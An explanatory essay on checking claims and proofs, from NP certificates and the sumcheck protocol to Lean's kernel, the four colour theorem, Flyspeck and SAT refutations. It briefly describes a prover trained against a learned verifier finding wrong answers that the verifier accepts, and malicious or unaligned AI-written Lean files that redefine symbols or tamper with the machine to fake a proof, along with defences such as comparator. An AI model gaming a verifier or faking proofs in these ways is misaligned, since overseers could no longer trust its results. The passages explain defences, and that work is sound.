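Suppose a teacher wants to divide a class into two groups so that no two children who quarrel are in the same group. If this is possible, the certificate is a list of the two groups. If it is impossible, the certificate is an odd number of children arranged in a ring, each of whom quarrels with the next. The groups would have to alternate around the ring, and with an odd number they can't. Mehlhorn notes that a simple change to the standard algorithm makes it output one of these certificates.

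A successful division into three groups is as easy to check as a division into two. But some classes can't be divided this way, and nobody knows of a type of short certificate that would prove it for every such class.

Computer scientists call the class of such problems NP. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" has a short certificate that can be checked quickly, and no certificate passes the check when the answer is "no". "Short" and "quickly" mean that the certificate's length and the checking time grow no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) describes NP as an exchange in which a prover with enormous computing power writes a certificate and a fast verifier reads it. Cole's factors are a certificate for the claim that 2^67 − 1 is composite. Programs that solve large logic problems also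 produce certificates, and some of these are very large.

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve, not just check, in time bounded by a fixed power of the question's length. Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP is also in P. It remains open even though the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted in October 2026, because that hypothesis, about how slow one problem in NP must be, was stronger than the conjecture that P and NP differ. If P equals NP, finding a short certificate is never drastically harder than checking it. Most researchers expect that P does not equal NP, but nobody has proved that factoring, for instance, has to be slow, and so far the gap between finding and checking is mostly a fact about known methods.

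### The sumcheck protocol

In NP, the verifier only reads a certificate. In interactive proofs, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in the 1980s, the verifier also sends the prover questions, usually random ones. An interactive proof must be complete, meaning that an honest prover can always get a true claim accepted, and sound, meaning that no prover, however powerful, has more than a small chance of getting a false claim accepted.

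The sumcheck protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised around 1990, is the standard example. It checks a claim about the sum of a polynomial's values over every way of setting its variables to 0 or 1. For example, f(x, y) = x + 2xy has the values 0, 0, 1 and 3 at (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), so the sum is 4. The arithmetic is modulo 101, meaning that only the remainder after division by 101 is kept. A polynomial with a hundred variables would have about 10^30 values to add. The protocol lets the verifier avoid adding them all by fixing one variable at a time.

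To start, the prover claims that the sum is 4.

In round 1, the prover leaves x as a variable, sums over y alone, and sends the result, f(x, 0) + f(x, 1) = x + 3x = 4x. The verifier substitutes x = 0 and x = 1 and gets 0 + 4 = 4, which matches the claim. The verifier then picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 37, and substitutes it for x. Since 4 × 37 = 148, which is 47 modulo 101, the prover must now defend a smaller claim, that f(37, 0) + f(37, 1) = 47.

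In round 2, the prover sends f(37, y) = 37 + 74y. The verifier adds the values at y = 0 and y = 1 and gets 37 + 111 = 148, which is 47 modulo 101, as claimed. It then picks another random number, say 20, for y and gets 37 + 74 × 20 = 1,517, which is 2 modulo 101.

For the final check, the verifier calculates f(37, 20) from the original formula, which also gives 2, and accepts.

If the prover claims that the sum is 5, the true expression 4x would fail the first check, so the prover must send something else, such as 5x. The verifier accepts only expressions of the right degree, which here means straight lines, and two different lines agree in at most one place. The lines 4x and 5x agree only at x = 0, so 100 of the 101 possible choices of x leave the prover with another false claim. With x = 37, the false line gives 185, which is 84 modulo 101, while the true value is 47. In round 2 the prover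 must again send a false line, such as 37 + 10y, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 84. At y = 20 this line gives 237, which is 35 modulo 101, but f(37, 20) is 2, so the verifier rejects the claim.

The prover cheats successfully only if one of the two random numbers is a point where a false line meets the true one, so the chance of this is at most 2/101, or about 2 per cent. In general the chance is at most nd/p, where n is the number of variables, d the highest power of any one variable and p the prime that replaces 101. With a hundred variables, d = 1 and a prime near 2^61, the bound is about 4 in 10^17. The verifier does a hundred small checks and evaluates f once. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) gives an Isabelle-checked proof of the protocol's guarantees.

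An interactive proof is harder to pass on than a certificate. A prover who knew that the first random number would be 0 could send the false line 5x, answer honestly from then on, and pass every check. Anyone who reads the record later therefore has to trust that the prover could not predict the numbers.

### What IP = PSPACE adds

The sumcheck protocol handles the "no" answers that NP leaves out. The rules for three groups can be written as one long logical formula whose variables are all 0 or 1. Replacing "A and B" with A × B and "not A" with 1 − A turns the formula into a polynomial that equals 1 for every division that obeys the rules and 0 for every other. Its sum over all inputs is therefore the number of valid divisions, and the prover shows that none exists by showing that the sum is 0. The protocol does its arithmetic modulo a prime larger than the number of possible inputs, so a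 non-zero count cannot wrap round to 0.

Adi Shamir extended the method to PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory bounded by a fixed power of the question's length, however long it takes. PSPACE contains all of NP and also problems such as which player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. A winning strategy needs an answer to every possible reply, so writing it out as a certificate could take an enormous amount of space. As *State of the Art Report* (2023) recounts, Shamir proved in 1992 that every problem in PSPACE nevertheless has an interactive proof with a fast verifier. IP, the class of problems that have such proofs, contains nothing outside PSPACE, so the two classes are equal.

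The theorem puts no limit on the prover's work, and for the hardest problems in PSPACE, every known honest prover needs time that grows exponentially. Even so, interactive proofs have begun to appear in working software. A model checker is a program that tests whether a design can ever reach a forbidden state, and *iSMC* (2026) describes one that certifies its answers by interactive proof.

### Training models to prove their answers

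Someone may know that a language model gets 90 per cent of algebra questions right on average, but not whether a particular answer is right. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) propose training a model to produce an answer and then prove to a fixed verifier that the answer is correct. The verifier is a program that people have written for one kind of problem and shown to be sound.

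A model is β-self-proving if, on questions drawn from a given distribution, the verifier accepts its answer with probability at least β. If the verifier's chance of accepting a wrong answer is at most s, the model must be right on at least β − s of those questions. Because β is an average over the distribution, it may fall when the questions change. The bound s, known as the soundness error, holds for every question and every model, including a badly trained or malicious one. A poor model therefore wastes its user's time with answers the verifier rejects, but the verifier very rarely accepts a wrong one.

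Amit and colleagues describe two training methods. In one, the model learns to imitate records of successful exchanges between an honest prover and the verifier. In the other, it generates its own exchanges with the verifier, and training reinforces those the verifier accepts. Their experiment used greatest common divisors, where the proof is a pair of numbers like −3 and 7 above. According to the Paper Notes summary of *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, the best result was 96 per cent of answers proved, after training on records annotated with intermediate steps. Euclid's algorithm solves the same problem perfectly, so the experiment shows that the training can work but not yet that it is useful.

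Amit and colleagues regard reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, now a common way to train language models, as an implementation of their second method. The two are only partly alike, because in much of that training the "verifier" compares the model's final answer with a stored correct one. A user who asks the finished model a new question has no stored answer and so cannot run this check.

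Other researchers train the verifier as well as the prover, which extends the approach to problems for which nobody can write a verifier by hand. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) studies such pairs of models. However, a learned verifier has no proof of soundness, and a prover trained against it may find wrong answers that it accepts. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) addresses the accuracy that a model can lose when it learns to make its solutions checkable. It keeps the solver fixed and uses a second model to rewrite the solution for the verifier, with the requirement that the answer stay the same. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) applies a learned verifier to each step of a chain of reasoning. It proves that several weak models can together become far more reliable, provided that at each point at least one of them has a reasonable chance of producing a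 correct next step. Training that verifier requires a source of correct judgements, which users usually lack.

The verifier is often a person. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that classical theory assumes a verifier who carries out every check exactly, but people reviewing a model's answer make mistakes. The students who accepted an age of 114 from a calculator could easily have checked the answer but did not.

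### Questions with no cheap check

Some problems have been proven to need an amount of memory that grows exponentially with the size of the input. They therefore lie outside PSPACE, and no fast verifier can check a single prover's answers to all of them. One such problem is deciding whether two text-search patterns match exactly the same texts, when the patterns may include an instruction to repeat a part twice. More often, nobody has found a quick check, or producing the evidence would take more computation than any prover could do. A program's reported length for a delivery route through 500 towns is easy to confirm, but it is much harder to confirm that no shorter route exists. Nicely could check another person's count of the primes only by counting them again.

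All these methods also need an exact definition of a right answer, because a sound verifier rejects any answer that does not fit it. Nobody can define a right medical diagnosis, forecast or summary of a long document in a way that a program could apply.

Theorems about infinitely many cases have an exact definition of truth, but they often lack the kind of evidence Alpöge supplied. If the Jacobian conjecture is also false in two dimensions, someone may one day show it with another formula. If it is true there, only a proof can show it. A proof can be far longer than the statement it proves, and a computer can check it only after someone has written out every step.

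## How a proof assistant checks a proof

Adding zero to a number leaves it unchanged. In Lean, n + 0 = n follows immediately from the definition of addition, but 0 + n = n needs a proof. That proof is short enough to follow from the text a person types to the tests made by the kernel, the small part of a proof assistant that checks whether a proof follows the rules of the logic.

### The statement and the script

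Lean's logic starts without numbers, as leannotes' *From Nil to Nat* explains, and even without an equals sign. The library defines them. A natural number is either zero or succ n, the successor of another natural number n, so 3 is succ (succ (succ zero)). Lean's *Inductive Types* defines addition with two rules, one for each form the second number can take:

m + 0 = m

m + succ n = succ (m + n)

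The first rule gives n + 0 = n. Neither rule says what 0 + n is until it is known whether n is zero or a successor, so 0 + n = n needs induction: prove the claim for 0, then prove that if it holds for a number k, it also holds for k + 1. A person or an AI system could write this in Lean as follows:

```
theorem zero_add (n : Nat) : 0 + n = n := by
  induction n with
  | zero => rfl
  | succ k ih => exact congrArg Nat.succ ih
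```

The first line gives the theorem's name and formal statement. The word "by" introduces a script of commands called tactics. The tactic "induction" splits the problem into two goals. The first is 0 + 0 = 0, and "rfl" (short for reflexivity) proves it because both sides compute to the same number. The second is 0 + (k + 1) = k + 1, with the assumption 0 + k = k available as "ih" (induction hypothesis). The last line proves this goal by applying succ to both sides of the assumption.

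Naskrecki's *Introduction to Lean* instead ends a similar script with a rewriting tactic, which replaces one side of a known equation with the other. Another option is the tactic "simp", which tries many simplifying facts and often proves such goals without any hints.

### Statements as types

Programming languages sort data into types, such as whole numbers and text, and many reject a program that multiplies a number by a word. Lean uses the same mechanism for proofs. A statement such as 0 + 3 = 3 is a type, and the objects of that type are its proofs. The false statement 0 + 3 = 4 is also a type, but it has no objects as long as the logic is consistent. Lean therefore checks a proof by checking that an object has the type its author claims.

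The form of a statement determines what kind of object counts as its proof. A proof of "P and Q" is a pair, a proof of P and a proof of Q. A proof of "P implies Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. A proof that some number has the square 4 is also a pair, such as the number 2 and a proof that 2² = 4. A proof that 0 + n = n for every n is a function that takes any number, say 5, and returns a proof that 0 + 5 = 5.

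Tactics are programs that build these objects, which are called proof terms. From the script above, Lean builds a term like this one, with some details left out:

```
fun n =>
  Nat.recAux (motive := fun x => 0 + x = x)
    (Eq.refl (0 + 0))
    (fun k ih => congrArg Nat.succ ih)
    n
```

The term is a function of n. Nat.recAux is the principle of induction, and LeanSearch's *Init.Data.Nat.Basic* lists it as the version the induction tactic uses. It takes four inputs: the property to prove (the "motive"), a proof for 0, a function that turns a proof for k into a proof for k + 1, and the number n. Eq.refl a is the standard proof that a = a.

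### What the kernel tests

The kernel receives the statement and the term, but not the script. It works out the type of each part of the term and compares it with the type required there.

1. Eq.refl (0 + 0) is a proof of 0 + 0 = 0 + 0, but the induction principle needs a proof of 0 + 0 = 0. The kernel computes 0 + 0 with the first rule of addition and gets 0, so the two types match.

2. The next part takes k and a proof ih of 0 + k = k. Applying succ to both sides gives succ (0 + k) = succ k, while the induction principle needs 0 + succ k = succ k. By the second rule of addition, 0 + succ k is succ (0 + k), so these types match too.

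3. The induction principle now yields a proof of 0 + n = n. The whole term therefore takes any n to a proof of 0 + n = n, which is what the statement requires.

These steps compute with a few rewriting rules. One replaces a name with its definition, another puts an input into a function, and a third selects the right case once a number is known to be zero or a successor. According to leannotes, the kernel has only two more, for local definitions and for a construction called a quotient.

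An attempt to prove the false statement 1 + n = n in the same way fails only at the zero case. The step from k to k + 1 is valid, because 1 + k = k implies 1 + (k + 1) = k + 1. But the zero case needs a proof of 1 + 0 = 0. The kernel computes 1 on the left and 0 on the right, so it rejects the term.

Longer proofs work the same way, except that their terms mostly refer to earlier theorems by name. The kernel has already checked those theorems and does not recheck them when a new proof uses them. Naskrecki credits this sharing with making a library the size of Mathlib, which had about 283,000 theorems in 2026, feasible.

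### Milner's design and de Bruijn's

The kernel is a program and can have bugs, so designers try to minimize the part that must be correct. They use two main designs.

In the 1970s, the British computer scientist Robin Milner developed one way for a proof assistant to check a proof. His first proof checker, at Stanford, stored every step of a proof, but its computer could address little more than a megabyte of memory, which dozens of researchers shared. His next system, Edinburgh LCF, carried out each step but kept only the resulting theorems. His colleague Mike Gordon compared this to a lecturer with a small blackboard who rubs out the early parts of a proof to make room for the rest.

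A proof assistant that doesn't store proofs needs another way to guarantee that each theorem has one. Paulson (2017), in *Computational Logic*, explains how Milner used the programming language ML to do this in LCF. All theorems have a single type, thm, and only functions that carry out the rules of the logic can create them. For example, CONJ takes the theorems A and B and returns the theorem "A and B". Users can write whatever programs they like, but ML rejects any attempt to make a thm another way. To prove 0 + n = n, a program would give the induction rule one theorem for the zero case and another for the step, and get the general theorem back. It could then discard the other two. The proof assistants HOL Light and Isabelle descend from LCF. Lean, by contrast, treats each statement as a type of its own.

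The other design takes its name from the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn, who began Automath, a project to formalise mathematics, in the 1960s. A proof assistant meets the de Bruijn criterion if a small, separate program can check its proofs, so the assistant has to produce each proof in full. Lean and Rocq meet the criterion because their proofs are terms like the one above.

Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, defends Milner's design in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (2022). He points out that proofs have grown as fast as computers, and that it is still easy to run out of memory on a machine with 32 gigabytes. ML already ensures that every theorem comes from the rules, so he thinks correctness does not require storing the proofs. He complains that supporters of the de Bruijn criterion "betray a feeling of moral superiority".

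If a proof assistant stores its proofs, a sceptic who distrusts both a proof and the software that produced it can check the proof with a program of their own. They then have to trust only that program and the logic. Paulson concedes that Milner's design doesn't give a sceptic a stored proof to check. A sceptic can rerun the script, but this uses the same kernel, so a bug in it could have the same effect again, just as a second Pentium repeated the first one's wrong quotient. This limitation matters little to someone checking their own work, but more when a stranger or an AI system supplies the proof and a lot depends on it.

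Paulson also wants proof scripts that people can read, which neither design provides. Many mathematicians want some assurance that does not depend on computers, and they regard a second checker as just more code. A readable script can also expose a wrong definition, because the steps of the proof will not go as a reader expects.

### Why the source of a proof does not matter

In both designs, soundness doesn't depend on the tactics being correct. In LCF, a tactic for proving "A and B" splits the goal into A and B, and returns a function that will call CONJ once the user has proved both. If a faulty tactic returns only A as a goal, the user proves A and the function then fails or produces some other theorem. It can't produce "A and B", because CONJ needs both parts. Paulson (2012) writes in *LCF + Logical Frameworks = Isabelle* that such a tactic "doesn't violate soundness, but it wastes your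 time!" In Lean, a faulty tactic builds a term of the wrong type, which the kernel rejects. The tactics and other software around the kernel run to tens of thousands of lines, so users have much less code to trust.

The same reasoning applies to search programs and language models. A model may suggest a proof because its training data included a similar one, or for no good reason, but the kernel tests the resulting term in the same way. Coretto (2026), in *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics*, describes the routine this allows, in which the model proposes a proof, Lean rejects it, and the error message guides the next attempt. Trying a strategy that fails takes minutes instead of days. The kernel protects the correctness of accepted proofs, but it does not make the model better at finding them.

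A proof assistant also lets people combine work from sources they have no time to vet. The Equational Theories Project, launched in September 2024, took 4,694 simple laws about an operation on two inputs, such as the commutative law (x ∘ y = y ∘ x), and asked whether each law implies each of the others. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants had settled all 22,028,942 questions by April 2025. Some proofs came from people and others from several kinds of automated prover. Earlier online collaborations had relied on moderators to review contributions, but nobody could have reviewed twenty million statements. This project instead required every result in Lean, so participants did not have to trust each other's programs. About 37 per cent of the implications were true, and only 10,657 of those needed a direct proof, because the rest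 followed from these by general rules. Refuting one false implication and formalising the refutation took several months and about 4,000 lines of Lean.

### Axioms and "sorry"

When the kernel accepts a theorem, it has established that the conclusion follows from the theorem's hypotheses, the definitions and whatever axioms the proof uses. Mathlib rests on three axioms, which Lean's *Axioms and Computation* explains:

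- **Propositional extensionality:** if two statements imply each other, they are equal, so either can replace the other anywhere.
- **Quotient soundness:** when a construction groups objects by some relation, such as having the same remainder on division by 7, related objects give the same group.
- **Choice:** from any type that has at least one object, one can take an object, even with no method for finding it.

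Together the three axioms imply that every statement is either true or false, which most mathematicians take for granted. The proof of 0 + n = n above uses none of them. It does not need the usual axioms for whole numbers either, because in Lean those are theorems that follow from the rules for defining types. Anyone who accepts the kernel's result also accepts those rules.

Users can add their own axioms, and the kernel cannot check whether they are true. Lean's *Axioms* gives an example in which a user declares a false statement as an axiom and then uses it to prove that 2 = 5. The kernel correctly accepts this proof because 2 = 5 follows from the false axiom.

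The most common extra axiom is sorryAx, which can prove anything. People write "sorry" in place of an unfinished proof so that they can work on other parts first. Lean then uses sorryAx to treat the missing piece as proved, and prints a warning where the "sorry" appears. Because the warning appears only there, a theorem that relies on the unfinished one can look complete in the editor.

### Letting the kernel compute, or trusting compiled code

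Some statements can be proved by arithmetic alone, such as 0 + 1 + 2 + … + 1,000 = 500,500. The tactic "decide" can prove a statement like this with a very short term that amounts to an instruction to compute, which the kernel carries out while it checks the term. A short proof can therefore take a long time to check.

The kernel follows its rewriting rules one at a time, which is slow, so it hands natural numbers to a fast arithmetic library instead of counting successors, according to Lean's *Logical Model*. Shortcuts like this add to the code that must be trusted. Mario Carneiro, a specialist in proof checkers, said in a discussion that such shortcuts had already introduced two soundness bugs (Carneiro, Rute and Voss, 2025).

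With the tactic "native_decide", Lean translates a computation into machine code, runs it and adds the answer as an axiom. This is far faster than running it in the kernel, but anyone relying on the theorem has to trust the compiler as well as the kernel. They also have to trust any faster versions of functions that programmers have supplied for compiled code. If one of those gives a different answer from the function it replaces, native_decide can prove something false. A separate checker can't redo the computation, because it doesn't have Lean's compiler. Since Lean 4.29, a theorem's list of axioms has included a separate entry for each computation accepted this way.

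### How an outsider validates a proof

The Lean reference manual describes a series of increasingly strict checks. In everyday work, it is enough to look for the two blue ticks the editor shows beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted it. The ticks show that the theorem's own proof is complete, but not that everything the proof relies on is complete.

Next, the command "#print axioms" lists every axiom that a theorem uses, directly or through other theorems. If the list contains nothing beyond the three standard axioms, the proof relies on no "sorry" and no added assumption. A program called lean4checker then replays the stored proofs through the kernel, because a script can use low-level features of Lean to record a theorem that the kernel never checked.

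All these checks rely on the author being reasonably honest. A Lean file can run any program while Lean processes it, so a malicious author could use one to tamper with the computer or change what the symbols in the statement mean. For instance, the author could redefine addition so that m + n always equals n, and then prove "0 + n = n" in one step. Lean's manual groups unreviewed AI-written proofs with malicious ones, and recommends the strictest check for high-risk cases, such as prize competitions and "unaligned AI".

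Rute (2025) proposed the main idea in May of that year: a trusted party writes down the statement, and a program compares it with the statement that the candidate proof actually proves. The organisation that develops Lean built such a tool, called comparator, and its public leaderboard for AI provers now uses it to accept solutions. As Lean's *Comparator* describes it, the person who wants the proof writes a challenge file that contains the theorem with "sorry" in place of a proof. The prover supplies a solution file that contains the same theorem with a real proof. The tool then takes these steps:

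1. It processes each file in a sandbox, which limits what any code in the file can do to the computer, and exports the results as plain data.
2. It confirms that the theorem, and every definition its statement depends on, is the same in both files. The redefined addition would fail at this point.
3. It confirms that the proof uses only axioms on a permitted list.
4. It replays the whole solution through Lean's kernel and, if the user chooses, through a second kernel called nanoda.

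Other programmers developed nanoda separately, in a different programming language, so a false theorem would have to pass two different programs. D. F. Ferguson took the same precaution when he calculated π from a second formula. Using two kernels has the same weakness as his method, because an error in the logic they share would affect both. The user also has to rely on the sandbox, on comparator and on having written the right statement in the challenge file.

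A challenge can also leave a definition blank for the solver to fill in, and then passing comparator is not enough. Suppose the challenge is to prove that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to X, where the solver is meant to replace X with "true" or "false". A solver could instead replace X with the Riemann hypothesis and prove that it is equivalent to itself. The kernel would correctly accept this proof, so the developers say that someone or something else must always check how the solver filled in the blank.

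### The de Bruijn factor

Formal proofs are usually longer than the proofs that mathematicians write for each other. The de Bruijn factor is the length of the formal version divided by the length of the ordinary one. People usually compress both files before measuring them, so that long names and blank space have little effect. The computer scientist Freek Wiedijk measured the factor for several formalisations around 2000 and found values of about four. Formalisation increased the time needed by much more than the length. He estimated that one page of an undergraduate textbook took about a week to formalise.

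Much of the extra length comes from conditions that an ordinary proof leaves unstated. Statisticians often justify swapping a limit and an integral by writing "by dominated convergence". Coretto shows that the same step in Lean requires four proofs: that each function is measurable, that some integrable function dominates them all, that the bound holds almost everywhere, and that the sequence converges almost everywhere.

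The factor also depends heavily on who or what writes the formal proof. The later version of the Riemann proof, for example, was less than 1/200 as long as the first.

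## Proofs that rest on exhaustive computation

Mathematicians have long written proofs that end in a list of cases, but until the 1970s people could work through the list themselves. In June 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, at the University of Illinois, finished a proof that every map needs at most four colours. The proof required ruling out 1,482 arrangements of countries, which only a computer could do. Nearly thirty years passed before a proof assistant checked a proof of the theorem from beginning to end.

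### Reducible configurations and unavoidable sets

In the four colour theorem, countries that share a stretch of border must have different colours, but countries that meet only at a point may share one. Every successful proof follows a plan that Alfred Kempe, an English barrister, published in 1879. Suppose some maps need five colours, and take one with the fewest countries, so that every smaller map needs at most four. Kempe tried to show that this smallest counterexample cannot exist.

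Suppose a smallest map that needs more than four colours contains a country with exactly four neighbours. Shrink that country to a point and colour the rest of the map with four colours. If the neighbours use three colours or fewer, a fourth is free for the missing country. Otherwise the neighbours are red, green, blue and yellow, in order around it. Consider the chain of all countries that can be reached from the red neighbour by crossing only red and blue countries. If the blue neighbour is not in this chain, swapping red and blue throughout the chain turns the red neighbour blue and frees red. If the blue neighbour is in the chain, the chain and the missing country form a ring that separates the green neighbour from the yellow one. A chain of green and yellow countries cannot cross the ring, so swapping those two colours in the green neighbour's chain frees green. In every case four colours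 are enough, which contradicts the assumption that the map needs more.

A configuration, meaning a small arrangement of countries, is reducible if an argument of this kind shows that it cannot occur in a smallest counterexample. Kempe thought he had also shown this for a country with five neighbours. But that case can need two swaps, and the first can break up the chain that the second relies on. Percy Heawood pointed out the mistake in 1890, after the proof had stood for eleven years.

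The rest of the plan is to show that every map contains at least one configuration from a given list. Such a list is called an unavoidable set. In their own account of the proof, Appel and Haken explain how to find one by a method that the German mathematician Heinrich Heesch introduced. Give each country with k neighbours a charge of 6 − k. If three countries meet at every corner of the map, which mathematicians can assume without loss, the charges always add up to 12. Countries with fewer than five neighbours are reducible, so suppose there are none. Each country with five neighbours starts with a charge of 1. Let it give 1/5 to each neighbour that itself has seven or more neighbours. The total is still 12, so at least one country must end with a positive charge:

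- A country with five neighbours keeps some charge only if one of those neighbours has just five or six neighbours itself.
- A country with six neighbours starts at 0 and receives nothing.
- A country with seven neighbours starts at −1, so at least six of the seven must give it charge, and two of those six must border each other.
- A country with eight neighbours starts at −2 and receives at most 8/5. Larger countries fall even further short.

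Every such map therefore contains two adjacent countries, one with five neighbours and the other with five or six. These two configurations form an unavoidable set, but neither is reducible, and a proof of the theorem needs an unavoidable set in which every configuration is reducible.

### Twelve hundred hours of computing

Appel and Haken found their set by trial and error. They chose rules for moving charge, tested the configurations that resulted, and changed the rules whenever a configuration failed the test, making some 500 changes in all. They analysed about 10,000 neighbourhoods by hand, and computers tested more than 2,000 configurations, of which 1,482 went into the proof. The testing took 1,200 hours on three computers. Most of that time went on configurations with a large ring of countries around them, because each extra country in the ring multiplied the computing time by about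 four. The largest rings had 14 countries. Thomas, in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*, counts almost 200,000 colourings of such a ring, and the computer must deal with all of them to show that one configuration is reducible.

Many mathematicians did not trust a proof of this kind. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026), some asked whether a surge of electricity could have made the computer miss the one configuration that mattered. But the journal's referees had already repeated the computer's part with a separate program. The part done by hand was harder to check, and Gonthier recounts in *A computer-checked proof of the Four Colour Theorem* that people found several small errors in it. Thomas describes the most thorough check he knew of, by a master's student named Schmidt, who had one year and got through about 40 per cent of one of the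 proof's two parts.

In 1993 Thomas and three colleagues tried to read the proof and soon gave up. They decided that it would be "easier, and more fun" to make their own, which took them a year (Robertson, Sanders and colleagues, 1994, *The Four-Colour Theorem*). Their proof, published in 1997, has 633 configurations and only 32 rules for moving charge. The argument that the set is unavoidable fills about 13,000 formal lines, which a computer could check in minutes and a person in a few months. Proving reducibility still required a computer.

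Thomas concedes that nobody had proved the compiler correct or the hardware infallible. He argues that the same computer error is very unlikely to appear on every machine and compiler, and far less likely than a human slip in the same number of cases. This is a good argument against random faults such as power surges, but Georges Gonthier, a computer scientist then at Microsoft Research, objects that running the same code repeatedly cannot reveal the most common fault, a mistake by the programmer (Gonthier, in *Formal Proof*). Separately written programs are better evidence, and three students wrote or extended some for the 1997 proof, but the programmers could still share a misunderstanding about what the program was supposed to establish.

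### Gonthier's proof in Coq

In 2000 Gonthier set out to prove that part of the 1997 program was correct. He succeeded, but then had to ask whether he had specified the right task for the program. The only way to be sure was to formalise the whole theorem, so that the proof assistant would check the specification too. He finished in 2005.

He wrote a program in Coq's own language that tests whether a configuration is reducible, and proved that whenever the program returns "true", the configuration is reducible. Coq then ran the program on each of the 633 configurations, so the proof did not have to write out every colouring as a separate step. The formal proof for one configuration takes three short commands, although the computation behind it covers about 20 million cases. Lean's kernel uses the same technique when it does a sum while checking a proof.

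The computation was the easiest part to formalise. It took Gonthier a few months of part-time work, while the theory of maps took a few years. Other accounts of the theorem rely on pictures and well-known facts about curves in the plane, and he had to replace these with exact definitions.

Understanding what Gonthier proved requires reading about 30 lines that define maps and adjacency, and about 200 that define the real numbers. Nobody needs to review the other 60,000 lines for correctness. The proof still depends on the processor, the operating system, Coq and the compiler that built it. These are general-purpose products that many people test every day on other work, so they get far more testing than a program written for one theorem.

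Gonthier's check removed reasonable doubt about the theorem, but it did not give mathematicians the short explanation many wanted. The debate over whether such a proof counts as understanding has continued separately. His check also does not cover new proofs that use the same method. *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues, 2026) proves a stronger result that also gives a much faster way to colour large maps. The proof uses more than 8,200 configurations and must cover more than 2^100 neighbourhoods, which C++ programs sort into groups. A machine with 256 processor cores does all the checks in a couple of hours.

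This proof has no formal version. Inoue and colleagues say that one would need a proof system with an accepted formal account of C++, because a slower language could not handle the computation. Gonthier avoided that problem by writing his program inside Coq, but his computation was much smaller. Alternatively, the C++ programs could output certificates for a simpler, verified program to check. For now, readers can study the pseudocode, compare it with the code and run the programs. The team also asked Google's Gemini to check the work, but they note that this guarantees nothing. One of them, Carsten Thomassen, told Quanta Magazine that he would still like a proof that doesn't use a computer.

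### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler asserted that no packing of equal balls is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. That packing fills π/√18 of space, or about 74 per cent. Thomas Hales and his student Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in August 1998. By Bailey's count, the proof consisted of 250 pages of notes and three gigabytes of code, data and results.

The proof first reduces the problem from infinitely many balls to one ball and its neighbours. In the later version that Hales formalised, each ball has radius 1, and a ball's neighbours are those whose centres lie between 2 and 2.52 from its own. Each neighbour gets a score, which falls steadily from 1 at distance 2, where the balls touch, to 0 at distance 2.52. The claim is that the scores never add up to more than 12. In the grocer's pyramid, each ball touches twelve others and the next nearest are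 too far away to count, so the total is exactly 12.

If some cluster scored more than 12, joining its neighbouring balls would produce a network that satisfies a long list of conditions. One program lists all such networks. A second program relaxes the geometry of each network to linear inequalities and shows that these contradict each other, so no actual balls could fit the pattern. Such a contradiction has a simple certificate. For example, x ≥ 2, y ≥ 2 and x + y ≤ 3 cannot all hold, because adding the first two gives x + y ≥ 4. The proof also needs nearly a thousand harder inequalities, which a third program proves with interval arithmetic.

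The *Annals of Mathematics* gave the proof of the Kepler conjecture to twelve referees. Gábor Fejes Tóth, who led them, reported that they were 99 per cent certain it was correct but could not finish checking it. Hales (2024) writes in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that they quit, exhausted, after years of work. The full proof appeared in 2006 without complete certification. The journal also adopted a policy under which referees need not check computer code line by line but examine how the authors have guarded against errors.

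Hales had already announced an alternative to relying on referees in January 2003. His project, Flyspeck, formalised both the text of the proof and its computations, and a large international team completed it in 2014. It took about twenty work-years and half a million lines of code. Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015) report in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* that an ordinary processor can check the main part in five hours. The hard inequalities take about 5,000 processor hours, or nearly seven months on a single processor. At least three groups have rerun all the parts, and Mark Adams exported the main part to a separate proof assistant, HOL Zero, where it also passed.

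The team corrected hundreds of small errors while formalising the proof. The most serious was in the main estimate, which was also the hardest part to formalise. None of the errors was fatal, so the referees were right about the theorem, but their 99 per cent certainty did not mean they had judged every page to be correct.

Hales rewrote the 1998 proof during the Flyspeck project, using a different way of dividing up space that the French mathematician Christian Marchal introduced in 2007, so Flyspeck did not certify the original. For this reason Hales and colleagues do not claim that the original text or code was free of errors. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) had set the ultimate aim of a complete proof in a single proof assistant, but the final result came from more than one. The project used HOL Light to prove that the Kepler conjecture follows from the hard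 inequalities and the list of networks, and Isabelle to prove that the list is complete. Someone therefore has to confirm that the statement about networks means the same thing in both systems.

### Checking a solver's refutation

Flyspeck and the four-colour proof each needed checking software built around one theorem. Many other problems with enormous numbers of cases fit a common format, so one checker can serve them all. A SAT solver is a program that takes a logical formula and looks for a choice of true or false for each variable that satisfies it. The formula is a list of clauses, and at least one item in each clause has to hold. Take these four:

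1. a or b
2. a or not b
3. not a or b
4. not a or not b

Clause 1 rules out setting both variables to false. Clause 2 rules out a false with b true, clause 3 rules out a true with b false, and clause 4 rules out setting both to true. No assignment is left, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

With two variables anyone can see this, but with thousands the solver has to supply evidence, which it does by recording the new clauses it derives. Here the record needs only two lines. The first is the clause "a", and the second is the empty clause, which contains nothing that could be true and so stands for a contradiction.

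To check the first line, the checker supposes that a is false. Clause 1 then forces b to be true, but clause 2 forces it to be false. So a cannot be false, and the checker adds "a" to the list as a fifth clause. It can then check the empty clause without supposing anything. Since a is true, clause 3 forces b to be true and clause 4 forces it to be false, so the formula contradicts itself and the refutation is complete.

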